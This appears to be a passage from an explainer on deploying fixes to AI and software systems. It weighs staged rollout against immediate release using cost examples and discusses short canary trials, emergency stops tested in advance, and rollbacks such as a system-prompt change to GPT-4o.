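Staged rollout also delays good edits, which matters when an edit repairs a flaw that attackers are already using. A company should release the repair immediately if the attack would do more damage during the delay than staging is expected to prevent. Suppose staging takes two days and leaves half the copies unprotected on average. If an attack on the whole population costs $2 million a day, the delay costs $2 million. If the repair has a 2% chance of causing $50 million of damage that a staged rollout would have prevented, staging saves $1 million on average, so the company should release the repair at once. If the attack costs $500,000 a day, the delay costs $500,000, so the company should use stages.

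A company can usually run a trial shorter than two days. At ten million conversations a day, 1% of traffic is about 350 conversations in five minutes. If none of them fails, the company can be fairly confident that the repair breaks fewer than 1% of conversations. A five-minute trial is therefore enough to catch a fault that crashes most computers or disables most agents, and it gives attackers only five more minutes.

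Companies should also use the fast route only for urgent edits. CrowdStrike's file was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, not to stop an attack in progress. In December, Cloudflare was releasing an urgent repair gradually, but the outage came from a different change, which turned off an internal tool and could have waited.

An emergency stop, however, should reach every copy at once, because any copy left running can continue to do harm. OpenAI's central system does this for research jobs. But companies need to test the stop beforehand. In December, Cloudflare's engineers followed the standard procedure and turned off the testing tool with a switch that had worked in earlier incidents, but they had never used it on that type of rule.

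When a full reversal would be slow or risky, a company can first make a quick change that reduces the harm, as OpenAI did when it changed GPT-4o's system prompt before restoring the old weights.
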